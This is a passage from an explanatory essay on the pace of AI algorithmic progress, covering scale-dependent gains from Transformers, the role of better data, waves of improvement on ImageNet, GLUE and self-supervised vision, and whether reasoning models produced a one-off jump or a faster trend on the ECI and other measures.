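The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero. A forecaster who took 63% as the rate at which new methods will improve today's models might overestimate future progress.

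Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach analysis. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155×, doubling roughly every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

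*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but suggests this may be because companies were rapidly scaling up compute, which gave researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work well with a lot of it. If compute had stayed flat, they might have found other methods. The Gundlach result shows where past gains came from, but it can't show how fast research would have progressed with less compute.

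### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who helped produce the 22,000× estimate, objects that the first version used LSTM runs of under 10^17 operations to draw conclusions about models trained with 10^23. The LSTM trend has to be extrapolated even further than that. If a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations is more than a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need over 10^25 operations to match it, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run.

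Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping both curves at their measured values at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the analysis gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction remained the largest contributors throughout, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

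The choice of LSTM matters too. All the main comparisons use a single-layer design. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size the researchers tested, but it took the field years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same work for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap in exponents, which accounts for most of the result. Still, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

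The 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues are trying to explain is very uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used about 230 published results for models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. They got 22,000× by compounding the central rate from 2014 to 2023, and they warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000×. Over the same nine years, halving every 22 months would give a gain of only about 30×, while halving every 2 months would give an absurd 10^16×.

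The two estimates also cover different periods, nine years for the 22,000× and eleven for the 3,360×, so the remaining gap is wider than the factor of 6.5 between them. The estimated yearly rates are about 2.8× and 2.1×, a difference that compounds to roughly 27× over eleven years.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution directly and got a much smaller figure, 8.4× at 10^22 operations and 9.6× at 10^25. Their main formula used the same exponents for every architecture, so a switch to Transformers could lower the loss only by a fixed proportion. Versions that allowed the exponents to vary fitted the data almost as well. We therefore can't tell from historical results alone whether the gain grows with scale, which is why the Gundlach experiments are valuable despite their small size. In their later study combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues say they also lacked the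 data to test for scale dependence, so they assumed there was none.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a deeper problem with the 2024 method, which assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time. But some labs are ahead, and labs choose how much data and compute to use partly based on what their algorithms can do. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the method attributes some of the algorithms' gains to the data and underestimates progress, but if better algorithms let labs use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation between algorithm quality and data use.

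Controlled experiments suggest the second error. They give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of more data on loss, whereas the 2024 estimate was about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, Whitfill's first-pass correction makes progress about nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". But at that rate, compute requirements would halve only every six years, and nine years of progress would amount to a gain of about 3×. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a larger gain of 7.9×, even at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is small, so the full correction is probably too strong.

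### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Ho finds this plausible. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting post-training (the training that follows the initial phase). Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would be a factor of about a million, yet the two designs don't look a million times different. He thinks better data and scale dependence both contributed. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

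Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over the six years, which is well below the product of the two separate factors, 44.

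All seven recipes were Transformers, so the experiment began after the largest architectural change. Its results fit the Gundlach account of progress after the Transformer, since model recipes improved by only 24% a year. But better data added 51% a year through a long series of improvements in collecting and filtering web pages, which looks much more like Hanson's many small steps.

The gains from better data may be smaller in leading models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and so benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can absorb more text of every kind. They also think compute efficiency understates the value of model research, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, and an experiment at 10^19 operations would not measure most of that benefit.

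OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat now matches its performance for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering optimisations for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that the drop in cost can be explained without a new architecture.

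Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. More training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the leading models, whose compute grew about 5,000-fold. This fits the idea that the field was making progress by scaling up an earlier discovery, the Transformer. The result can't confirm that idea, because the analysis assumes that better methods help by the same factor at every scale. If the Transformer helps more at larger scales, the analysis would count the extra benefit as an effect of compute.

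Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency improvements shared across the field amounted to a 7.5× gain between roughly early 2023 and late 2024. That is large for a period with no change on the scale of the Transformer or Chinchilla, and it counts against the view that progress between large ideas is negligible.

Developers report a mixture of small and large improvements. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. About thirteen 1.2× improvements compound to 10×, so the largest improvements contribute more than the smallest only if fewer than thirteen small ones arrive for each large one. Amodei guessed that the total was about 4× a year, but Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company that adds chips may lose efficiency in connecting them,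 fix the problem, and record an algorithmic gain that only restored the earlier efficiency.

### When a large idea would arrive as a jump

The Transformer's gains came gradually because researchers discovered it when training runs were still small. If they had kept using LSTMs until 2023, most of its advantage would have arrived at once. An idea whose benefit grows with scale therefore causes a larger jump the later researchers find it. Forethought makes the same point with the example of a method that gives a 3× gain today but might give 100× if researchers discovered it after a large increase in compute.

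However, the growing advantage also makes such an idea harder to miss. In Forethought's example, a good Transformer would beat an LSTM by 1,000× in 2026, and even a badly built one would beat it by perhaps 100×. Researchers with large computers would probably notice. The most surprising methods would be those that do worse than existing ones in small tests and overtake them only at a scale nobody has tried. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, which would favour companies that can afford the largest experiments.

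Other innovations whose gains grow with compute may already be in use. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7× at 10^22 operations in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. In September 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues reported in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that enlarging a network during training improves the scaling exponent. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model used about one-twentieth of the compute to match a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, and the advantage increased with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so some of the saving may come from other improvements made since.

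None of these examples resembles the breakthrough that Byrnes expects. He reads the history of language models as mild support for his view, because he thinks the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10× since the Transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction. That would mean researchers quickly got close to the algorithm's limit. But his scenario also needs a method that works with very little compute, and the Transformer's advantage was smallest at low compute. A small team comparing it with an LSTM at 10^15 operations would have seen a gain of less than tenfold, and would have needed far more compute to see how much larger the advantage becomes at scale.

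## The case that each innovation opens a wave of fast gains

A third view is that a large innovation matters mainly because it makes many small improvements possible at once. On this view, a burst is the period in which researchers make those improvements. Progress slows when the easy ones run out, and stays slow until someone finds another method.

### How a wave builds and fades

Suppose a new kind of network beats the established method on a well-known benchmark. Its size, training schedule and data are all first guesses, so even simple changes are likely to help. Other researchers switch to the new method, and companies start paying for larger versions. Because everyone reports scores on the same test, groups soon copy the changes that worked for others. Eventually the remaining improvements become small and expensive to find.

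A simple model shows why this produces an S-curve. Let G be the total gain that the new method makes possible and g the part researchers have found so far. Let e be the share of the remainder that they find in each half-year, which depends on how many people are looking. The gain in the next half-year is then

e · (G − g)

With constant effort, the first half-year would bring the largest gain and each later one less. But few people work on a method when it first appears. Suppose the total available gain, G, is 10 points, and the share of the remaining gain captured each half-year, e, rises from 10% to 30% to 50% as researchers arrive, then stays there. The half-yearly gains are 1.0, 2.7, 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8 points. Progress slows in the second year even though just as many people are working on the method.

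A single S-curve levels off for good, so a forecaster who extends its steep middle part will overshoot badly. A series of S-curves added together can keep rising, and the shape of the total depends on how far apart the waves start. If a wave like this one began every three years, the half-yearly gains would vary between about 0.4 and 3.2 points. If one began every year, the waves would overlap and the total would rise by about 5 points every half-year, which looks like a straight line. Progress that comes in waves can therefore still follow a smooth long-run trend.

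### Image recognition from AlexNet to ResNet

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest held from 2010 to 2017, is the best-documented case. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction since the previous winner listed |
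|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% over two years |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014). AlexNet's error is often given as 15.3%, but that figure is for a version also trained on extra images. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%.

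AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump was equal to 3 years of earlier progress on the raw error rate, 4 years on its logarithm and 6 years on its reciprocal, all short of its ten-year threshold. AlexNet was clearly a jump, but nobody can say with much confidence how large it was, because the earlier progress is a single drop in the error rate, from 28.2% to 25.8%, and the organisers changed the list of categories both before and after the 2011 contest.

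The years after AlexNet are more informative. If the error had gone back to falling by 9% a year, it would have been about 12.6% in 2015, more than three times ResNet's. The 2014 and 2015 improvements each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did. In percentage points, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 was the largest, followed by gains of 4.7, 5.1 and 3.1 over the next three years. The wave therefore peaked in 2015 by share of errors removed, but in 2012 by percentage points.

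The gains then slowed on both scales. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), published two months after ResNet, reports an error of 3.08%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 2.25% for 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. Error had fallen by about 21% a year since ResNet, although few errors were left to remove by then.

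The improvements also built on one another. AlexNet had eight layers, and by 2014 the best networks had around twenty. In February 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* introduced a way to keep the values inside a network in a stable range during training. Their system's error was 4.82%, below the human figure of 5.1% given in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*. That figure comes from the better of two trained annotators. ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits with beating the human figure first, came ten months later.

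Once researchers could train deeper networks, they ran into another problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, even on the images it had trained on. They had each block of layers learn only the difference between its desired output and its input, F(x) = H(x) − x, and then added the input back. If a block isn't useful, its layers can output zero, and the input passes through unchanged. This cut the share of images that the 34-layer network got wrong on its first guess from 28.5% to 25.0%, without adding any parameters. The same change let them train a network with 152 layers.

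The shared test helped spread such ideas. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers adopted batch normalization because it improved ImageNet scores. They adopted dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for the same reason.

### BERT and the human baseline on GLUE

The second case is about language. GLUE, released in 2018, averages scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports a best score of 63.7 for a system whose pretraining covered only individual words. Three models from 2018 that first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text scored higher: ELMo reached 66.5, OpenAI's GPT 72.8, and Google's BERT, released that October, 80.2.

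Google also published BERT's code and trained parameters, so other groups could start from a trained model. Some trained it on a related task before the one they cared about, and others trained it on several tasks together. Nangia and Bowman (2019) report in *Human vs. Muppet* that the best score had reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019. Wang and colleagues report that it had reached 88.4 by early July, about nine months after BERT, which put it above the estimated human score of 87.1.

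Much of the final gain came from a single task, WNLI, in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. WNLI has only 634 training examples, and in May no system on the leaderboard did better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1. Researchers then found a way to generate more training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4. Since WNLI is one of nine tasks, this added 2.8 points to the average. Without it, the July record would have been about 85.6, still below the human baseline. Gains on the other eight tasks after BERT added about 5.4 points to the average, less than BERT's own 7.4-point lead over GPT.

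The human baseline is also shaky. Nangia and Bowman call it conservative, because they hired non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. On one task, the hired workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in earlier work. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated a later leaderboard with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a very low score on any one task, and humans came first on both. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) finds similar weaknesses in SuperGLUE, the harder test that replaced GLUE, where some human scores are based on 100 examples per task. The date on which models passed humans therefore depends partly on definitions, but the models' scores still rose by more than 20 points in little over a year.

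### Self-supervised vision from CPC to BYOL

In the third case, researchers wanted networks to learn from images without labels. To measure progress, they froze a trained network, trained a single linear layer on top of it using ImageNet's labels, and counted how often the top prediction was correct. A high score meant the network had already learned to separate the categories.

In July 2018, a DeepMind team introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a network to predict one part of an image from another by picking the right patch from among wrong ones. CPC scored 48.7%, about 9 points above the best earlier method in the team's comparison. Most of the later methods compared whole images instead, training the network to give two altered copies of a photograph similar representations.

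| Date | Method | Accuracy of the linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | CPC (DeepMind) | 48.7% |
| November 2019 | MoCo (Facebook) | 60.6% |
| February 2020 | SimCLR (Google) | 69.3% |
| March 2020 | MoCo v2 (Facebook) | 71.1% |
| June 2020 | BYOL (DeepMind) | 74.3% |

All of these scores are for the 50-layer ResNet, except CPC's, which is for a larger network. The same ResNet scores about 76.5% when it trains with labels from the start. MoCo, from a team led by ResNet co-creator Kaiming He, stored representations of earlier images so that a network could compare each new image with thousands of others on ordinary hardware. SimCLR used stronger image distortions, a small extra network during training and very large batches. BYOL removed the comparison with other images.

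MoCo v2 shows how the gains spread. A month after SimCLR appeared, the Facebook team added SimCLR's stronger distortions and extra network to MoCo, along with a small change to the training schedule. These changes raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.5% with the same length of training, and training four times as long raised it to 71.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from borrowed ideas rather than extra compute.

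After BYOL, progress on this measure slowed sharply. DeepMind's ReLICv2 reached 77.1% in January 2022, a gain of 2.8 points in nineteen months. The gain in the seven months between MoCo and BYOL had been 13.7 points. That earlier rise was more gradual than the table suggests if networks of all sizes are counted, because one method had already reached 68.1% with a larger network by mid-2019.

### What a thousand benchmark curves add

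These three cases are famous because they surged, so they can't show how common waves are. The best available check is a benchmark study by Ott and colleagues, who sorted curves into continuous growth, early saturation and late surges. The study is weak evidence for the wave view because waves could produce all three shapes, so almost any mixture would fit. A curve that starts late in a wave looks like early saturation, one that ends during a wave looks like a late surge, and overlapping waves look like continuous growth. Ott and colleagues even use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth.

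They sorted the curves with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar shapes without predefined categories. They included only curves with at least five record results spread over at least a year. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so a benchmark that improved by half a point can have the same curve as one that improved by fifty.

The data are patchy. Ott and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public database of results, where only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. From a sample of papers, they estimated that the database contained about a third of all record results. That estimate is based on only 14 papers that reported a record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing records make progress look more sudden than it was. For example, if a benchmark improves by 2 points three times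 and the first two records are missing, the database shows a single gain of 6 points.

Their measure of a gain's size, its share of a benchmark's total improvement so far, also depends heavily on when the data end. If the ImageNet contest had ended in 2013, AlexNet would account for 57% of the total improvement. With results up to 2017, it accounts for 36%. The sorting has the same weakness, because a curve that had stalled when the data ended may have surged since, and nobody could have told at the time whether it would. Akhtar and colleagues partly address this by separating saturated benchmarks from those whose top scores have bunched well below the ceiling. The second group has much more room for another wave.

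The clearest sign of a wave in the study is a slight clustering of large gains on language benchmarks around 2018 and 2019, when ELMo, GPT and BERT appeared. But researchers were also creating many new language benchmarks in those years, and Erdil and Sevilla found that the first few improvements on a benchmark tend to be the largest. The new benchmarks could therefore explain some of the clustering. Ott and colleagues found no simple pattern in computer vision.

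### Does the surge follow the idea or the attention?

Any promising method attracts researchers and money, and the fast gains that follow might owe more to them than to the method. On ImageNet, the method fairly clearly came before the growth in interest. The organisers list 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012, when AlexNet won, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that no team entered a deep learning system in the first two contests, one did in 2012, and nearly all did by 2014.

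AlexNet didn't need much money either. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five or six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Their account also makes it harder to say what the innovation was, because researchers had studied convolutional networks since the 1980s and the three credit the ImageNet dataset as the "essential missing ingredient". The wave began when they combined an old method with enough data and fast enough chips, so a forecaster who looked only for new ideas could have missed it.

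The typical team improved greatly because teams switched to a better method. By the organisers' figures, the median error fell from 27% in 2012 to under 18% in 2013, and half of the 18 teams that entered the classification task beat AlexNet's 16.4%. More entrants alone would raise the winning score, because more attempts give more chances of an exceptional one, but they would not explain the typical team's improvement.

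Comparisons that hold resources fixed also suggest that ideas account for a large share of the gains. ResNet's design reduced errors without extra parameters, and MoCo v2 gained more from borrowed ideas than from longer training. In ImageNet's object detection contest, where programs also had to locate objects, a University of Amsterdam team raised its score by 3.7 points by training the same system on a larger dataset. The team's improved method the following year added 5.8 points on that larger dataset. The causes are much harder to separate for GLUE, where Wang and colleagues credit larger models, more compute and more data as well as new methods.

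But researchers have to find those ideas, and attention brings people and money to the search. In the simple model above, more effort raises e and leaves G unchanged, so researchers collect the same gains sooner. The size of a wave would then depend on the innovation, not on how much attention it gets. Capsule networks, which Hinton's group presented in 2017 as an alternative to convolutional networks, are consistent with this. They attracted wide interest and many follow-up papers but never became competitive on ImageNet. One failure is weak evidence, though. Enough money may also help researchers find the next method sooner, in which case attention would affect the spacing of waves as well as their speed.

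### What would separate the three views

All three views allow for a smooth average with occasional leaps, so the best evidence for telling them apart comes from the year or two after a new method appears. If progress follows a steady trend, the broad average should soon return to its old rate, whatever individual benchmarks do. If a few large innovations set the pace, most of the gain should come from the new method itself, though it may grow with compute, and later refinements should add little. If innovations open waves, many groups should improve on the new method in quick succession, and their gains should shrink even while spending grows. Three disputed questions about recent developments can test these predictions: whether reasoning models brought a one-off jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress or a wave that is already fading; whether the acceleration of 2026 can continue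 without another new method; and whether the work that follows a model's release advances the state of the art or mostly produces more variants.

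## Whether reasoning models brought a jump or a faster trend

Reasoning models are a good test of the three views because more than two years of scores have built up since OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On most measures, later models improved faster than earlier ones had, which wouldn't have happened if reasoning models had brought only a jump. It's less clear when the faster growth began and how much of it reasoning models caused.

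### What changed in 2024

Before reasoning models, developers had improved language models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics problems and programming tasks. The model attempts each problem many times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to grade the steps by hand, so developers can train on a very large number of problems.

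Models trained this way write out long chains of working before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. This made compute at inference more useful, since the same model usually does better on a hard problem if it can work for longer.

Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, greater use of compute after training and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. A trend line can't show which of them mattered most, but pairs of related models give a rough idea of their combined effect. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. In the ECI figures that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the reasoning version scores 144.8 and the other 139.0, a difference equal to about eleven months of progress at the old rate. DeepSeek-R1 scores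 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, the model its developers started from.

### The reports of a scaling wall

Two months after o1-preview was released, several news organisations reported that progress was stalling. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

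OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4 and about 2 points above the trend for non-reasoning models. By that measure, progress in non-reasoning models hadn't stalled. But OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7. The reports were also about how much improvement companies were getting for their money, which a graph of scores against time doesn't measure. Pre-training may well have been giving worse returns while scores kept rising.

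Between o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose by almost 20 points. Anyone who forecast a general slowdown from the reports of slower returns from pre-training would have been wrong, because frontier progress was speeding up.

### Four measures and eight curves

The most careful test of what happened is Epoch's April 2026 report. Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

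- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that combines results from several tests, including FrontierMath and practice versions of a US mathematics competition;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual datasets.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

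| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump, a change of slope or both when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one bend | Two straight lines that meet | A change of slope without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
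| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that eventually grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A rate that becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can match old scores closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers compared the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its error on later scores. They then added the next observation and refitted the curve, repeating this until the data ran out. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each fit.

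Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning worked best for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The main conclusions held when the researchers replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when they used either of two daily series.

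When the researchers chose which curves to try, they already knew that reasoning models had been important. Nobody in June 2024 had reason to fit a separate line to a type of model that didn't yet exist. The test therefore shows that the split describes the change well, but not that forecasters could have predicted it.

The test also can't determine whether progress moved to a new constant rate or is still accelerating, though the data show that it became faster. The researchers tested the rankings by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether another curve took first place. On each measure, several of the curves with a continuously rising rate did nearly as well as the top-ranked curve. The two possibilities would give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2030.

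### Where the faster trend doesn't appear

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on in reinforcement learning. It may also be because the data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. If the data are too short, the result is weak evidence either way. The first explanation would matter more. A computer can check WeirdML's programming tasks, so it would mean that progress sped up only on checkable tasks that resemble the ones developers train on, not on all checkable tasks.

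The three measures that sped up all lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where companies have tried hardest to improve and automatic checking is easiest. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three unrelated tests would be. If developers train for the kind of task that benchmark designers like to use, all three can rise together without a matching improvement elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A record ECI score therefore doesn't guarantee competence in an ordinary office job. The result doesn't show that progress on such work was slow, since models could have improved a great deal and still fallen short.

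### How much of the lead came from the jump

By September 2026, there were enough reasoning models to estimate the two ECI trends separately. Epoch AI took the models that had set a record within their own group, and fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models and another to the 10 non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

In September 2024, the best non-reasoning model, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have reached about 143 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about three years ahead of that trend.

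The fitted lines show how much of that lead was there from the start.

| Date | Non-reasoning trend | Reasoning trend | Gap | Gap in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 161.9 | 18.2 | 2.8 |

The gap almost quadrupled from its initial 4.7 points, whereas a jump alone would have left it unchanged. The initial jump therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the lead in June 2026, and the faster trend for the rest. However, the non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the later values in that column are extrapolations. Nobody knows how good non-reasoning models would be now if companies had kept putting most of their effort into them.

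One recent comparison hints that the gap between the two kinds of model has widened. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May, close to where the old trend would have been. The difference was 15 points, compared with about 6 for the two Qwen models a year earlier. But OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, and part of the difference may come from Instant being smaller.

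This pattern counts against the steady view, which predicts that a broad average like the ECI would return to its old rate fairly soon. It fits both of the other views. The faster trend could come from many follow-up improvements, as the wave view predicts, or from one scale-dependent innovation whose benefit grew as companies spent more on it. The ECI alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, just as the smooth curve of algorithmic progress wasn't.

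Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives better-founded ranges for each score and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from the old method, but a change of that size would make little difference to a gap of 18 points, so the contrast between them should hold.

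The new index puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at 174. If the old trend had continued from September 2024, the best score would have been about 146 by then. The lead over the old trend had therefore grown to more than four years of progress at the old rate, even allowing for an error of about a point from comparing scores across the two methods.

### Why the break seems to come too early

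If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun in September 2024, when o1-preview was released, or later. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 put the start at 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The researchers took the 17 models that had set a record and tested 5,000 possible dates for a single change in the rate of progress, and 8 April fit best. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before o1-preview's release.

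Part of the explanation is that the method required the two lines to meet, so it could only represent a jump by starting the faster growth earlier. Epoch's September 2026 figures show how large this effect can be. The reasoning trend is 4.7 points above the other trend at the release of o1-preview, and the gap shrinks by 7.8 points for each year before that, so the lines cross about seven months earlier, in early February 2024. A bend in April is therefore roughly what this method would find if a jump and a faster trend had both arrived in September 2024.

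But non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up before then. GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the ECI for almost a year, which the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.5 to 137.6. A straight line through the nine record-setting non-reasoning models of that period rises by almost 11 points a year, much closer to the rate for reasoning models than to the 6 points usually quoted for their predecessors.

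On those figures, reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as the non-reasoning models released just before and alongside them, rather than more than twice as fast. That comparison probably understates the acceleration, because it starts right after a long pause. The pause may be partly measurement error, though. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and if its true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models improved by about 8.6 points a year over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The true acceleration is probably between these two estimates, and something other than reasoning models likely contributed to it.

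The time horizon fits the usual account better. On that measure, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. But there was hardly any jump at first. In the data for that analysis, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, against 19 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June. A new version of Sonnet, also a non-reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October. All three estimates are imprecise, and their ranges overlap widely. Still, the large gains came later, when o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024 and OpenAI's o3 reached 91 the following April. In September 2024, the time horizon alone gave little reason to think anything unusual had happened.

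### Whether growth from a small base will run out

Some forecasters accept that progress sped up but expect the faster trend to be temporary. They argue that companies began with so little reinforcement learning that they could cheaply increase it many times over, and that these cheap increases must end. They add that the acceleration began in 2024, long before AI was good enough at programming to speed up research much, so AI improving itself is not needed to explain it.

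Spending on reinforcement learning started low. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a single model. The article predicts much better results as companies increase their reinforcement learning budgets by a few more orders of magnitude.

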